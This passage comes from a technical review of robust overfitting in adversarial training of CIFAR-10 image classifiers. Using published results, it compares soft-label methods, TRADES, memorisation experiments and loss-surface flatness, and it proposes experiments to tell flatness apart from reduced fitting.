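In their longest runs, however, the robust test error of a fairly large network trained with a fixed learning rate rose and then fell after about 1,000 epochs. More training can therefore eventually undo some of the harm of overfitting.

### Experiments with softer targets

If one-hot labels cause the harm, softer ones should help. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, compared several remedies on a ResNet-18. Their own, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average $\hat p$ of the network's past predictions for each image and adds a penalty to the AT loss:

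$$-\ln q_y+w\,\|q-\hat p\|_2^2 .$$

Here $q$ is the prediction on the adversarial image and $w$ rises to 30 during training. Like TRADES, this method pulls the adversarial prediction towards a soft target, but it also keeps the one-hot label. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% |
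| Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% |

Label smoothing, which spreads probability equally over the wrong classes, helped least. Targets based on a network's own predictions did better, perhaps because they indicate which wrong classes an image resembles. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also uses such targets, and attributes robust overfitting to memorising noisy one-hot labels.

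Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which selects images with apparently reliable labels for the other, without softening the labels. Its gain of 1.9 points suggests that avoiding bad labels matters as well as softening labels. But Yu, Han and colleagues found that removing high-loss images shortly before overfitting began didn't prevent it, so the hardest images can't be the only problem.

These experiments show that soft targets can match the gain from TRADES, but they don't show that TRADES works through soft targets. A more direct test gives AT and TRADES the same softer labels. If soft targets explain the advantage of TRADES, its lead should shrink. Wu, Wang and Chen ran this test on a ResNet-18 with their self-distillation method, which mixes the label with the predictions of an averaged copy of the network.

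| Labels and checkpoint | AT | TRADES | TRADES's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, best | 48.81% | 50.10% | 1.29 |
| Softer, best | 50.38% | 51.02% | 0.64 |
| One-hot, end of training | 43.19% | 48.17% | 4.98 |
| Softer, end of training | 47.18% | 50.40% | 3.22 |

Softer labels halved TRADES's lead over AT at the best checkpoint and reduced it by about a third at the end of training. The change at the best checkpoint is small enough that it could be chance. If each score varied between runs as much as AT's did in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, the change in the lead would have a standard deviation of about 0.46 points. The self-distillation method also uses the softer labels in the attack, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of using them as training targets. With temporal ensembling, however, AT reached 50.59% and TRADES 49.77%, so TRADES no longer led. Soft targets probably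 explain part of TRADES's advantage.

Softer labels may also become redundant when data is plentiful. Gowal and colleagues tried label smoothing on both labelled and pseudo-labelled images and saw no improvement in any setting.

### Whether TRADES prevents memorisation

Dong, Xu and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, so that a network could fit the training set only by memorising it. Standard AT failed to converge, but a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training images. This result is evidence against the idea, suggested by the soft-target account, that TRADES makes training labels harder to memorise.

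TRADES memorised the random labels and AT didn't, which Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute to the clean cross-entropy term in TRADES. During the first 25 epochs of TRADES training, accuracy on clean images rose while robust accuracy didn't, so the network memorised the clean images first and learned to resist attacks on them later. AT has to do both at once, and its gradients change more abruptly as the weights move. When the researchers started AT with a clean cross-entropy loss and gradually shifted to the adversarial one, it also memorised the random labels.

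TRADES can therefore memorise labels that standard AT can't. Since it doesn't prevent memorisation in general, any protection it gives against overfitting on real labels must come from how it uses those labels.

### How weaker fitting could narrow the gap

Stutz and colleagues attribute the success of TRADES and extra data to regularisation that keeps the network from fitting its training images too closely. The last two columns, calculated from their error rates, divide the reduction in the gap, compared with AT, into the part due to weaker fitting (higher training error) and the part due to lower test error.

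| Method | Robust training error | Robust test error | Gap | Due to training error | Due to test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 10.7% | 62.8% | 52.1 | – | – |
| TRADES | 15.8% | 56.7% | 40.9 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| MART | 20.8% | 61.0% | 40.2 | 10.1 | 1.8 |
| AT with extra unlabelled images | 43.2% | 48.9% | 5.7 | 32.5 | 13.9 |

About 85% of MART's reduction in the gap between training and test error comes from more errors on the training images, and only 15% from fewer errors on the test images. Higher training error accounts for 70% of the reduction with extra data and slightly less than half with TRADES.

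Weaker fitting can also make a surface flatter. A hypothetical example is a two-class network whose margin on an attacked training image has two parts. Patterns that also occur in test images contribute 1, and patterns the network has memorised for that image contribute $b$. On a test image, the memorised patterns raise or lower the margin by $b$ at random. A weight shift moves each margin up or down by half the combined strength of the patterns, $(1+b)/2$.

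| | No memorisation ($b=0$) | Strong memorisation ($b=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on training images | 1 | 4 |
| Margin on test images | 1 | 4 or −2 |
| Training loss | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Test loss | 0.31 | 1.07 |
| Average rise in test loss after the shift | 0.02 | 0.14 |

In this example, memorisation alone creates the gap and makes the surface several times sharper. Anything that limits memorisation, such as more images or softer labels, will both shrink the gap and flatten the surface, even though flatness has no effect on test error. This would also explain why Kim and colleagues found that robust training loss tracks the gap much better than flatness does.

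But weaker fitting isn't enough by itself. In Stutz and colleagues' main comparison, five networks had robust training errors between 43% and 48%.

| Method | Robust training error | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |
| AutoAugment (varied image transformations) | 47.9% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 54.0% |
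| AWP | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 54.3% |
| Self-supervision (an extra task without labels) | 45.0% | 0.33 | 2.63 | 57.1% |
| Entropy-SGD | 46.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 58.6% |

Their test errors span almost ten points, so how closely a network fits its training images doesn't determine how robust it is. Flatness doesn't explain the range either, because Entropy-SGD has the flattest surface in the average case but the highest test error. What the network learns instead of memorised details seems to matter, and real extra images give it more to learn.

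### Flatness as a route or a by-product

All of this is compatible with flatness explaining robust generalisation. Stutz and colleagues suggest that strong regularisation works because it leads to flatter minima. On this view, extra data and soft targets improve robustness by making the minima flatter.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a theory of this kind for augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its training images. Like Walter and colleagues, they treat a small change to an image as equivalent to a change in the weights. If augmentation keeps the loss low throughout a neighbourhood of each image, the loss should also stay low in a neighbourhood of the weights, and this flatness gives a tighter generalisation bound.

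The theory gives limited support to the claim about adversarial training. It assumes networks with zero loss, and it compares the sharpest possible solutions with and without augmentation, which training may not find. Its bound on the loss also includes a term that depends on how many flat regions are needed to cover the whole weight space. For a network with 11 million weights and 50,000 images, that term alone is about 22 if the space is ten times as wide as a flat region's radius. The argument doesn't cover robust self-training, because extra photographs aren't small alterations of existing images.

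Experiments by Wu, Wang and Chen fit the idea of a shared route somewhat better. On a ResNet-18, their softer labels added 1.57 points to AT, 0.92 to AT with weight averaging, and 0.46 to AT with both weight averaging and AWP. On a Wide ResNet, the gains were 1.13, 0.13 and 0.25 points. Softer labels add less when training already includes a method that flattens the loss surface. But AWP and softer labels both limit memorisation, so weaker fitting would produce the same overlap.

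Stutz and colleagues made a more informative comparison by training one network with label smoothing and another with randomly changed labels. The two methods give the same target on average, but the results were very different.

| Method | Robust training error | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Robust test error, end | Robust test error, early-stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 10.7% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 62.8% | 54.6% |
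| Label smoothing | 8.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 | 61.2% | 54.0% |
| Label noise | 30.0% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 56.2% | 55.5% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Label smoothing made the network fit its training images slightly more closely than AT did. Label noise greatly weakened the fit and reduced test error at the end of training by 6.6 points, so the softness of the average target can't explain the difference between the two methods. But with early stopping, label noise was no better than AT. Weaker fitting seems to prevent robustness from declining late in training without raising its peak.

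Label noise also made the loss surface about as flat as extra images did, by both measures, but the network trained with label noise had a test error 7.3 points higher at the end of training. If extra images helped only by flattening the surface, the two networks should have been about equally robust. The comparison therefore suggests that extra images also help in other ways. It doesn't rule out a benefit from flatness, because the wrong labels could have cancelled part of that benefit.

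To tell whether flatness improves robustness or is only a by-product, researchers would need to change flatness while holding its likely causes fixed. They could train with extra images and add a penalty that keeps the loss surface as sharp as in standard AT. Much of the robustness gain from the images should disappear if it depends on flatness, but should remain if flatness is a by-product. The reverse experiment would flatten an AT network while keeping its training error and confidence unchanged, then check whether test robustness rises.

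Both experiments should measure flatness on training images, with the logits adjusted to a common scale. They should also compare early-stopped networks and repeat each setting several times, because TRADES's advantage is small.
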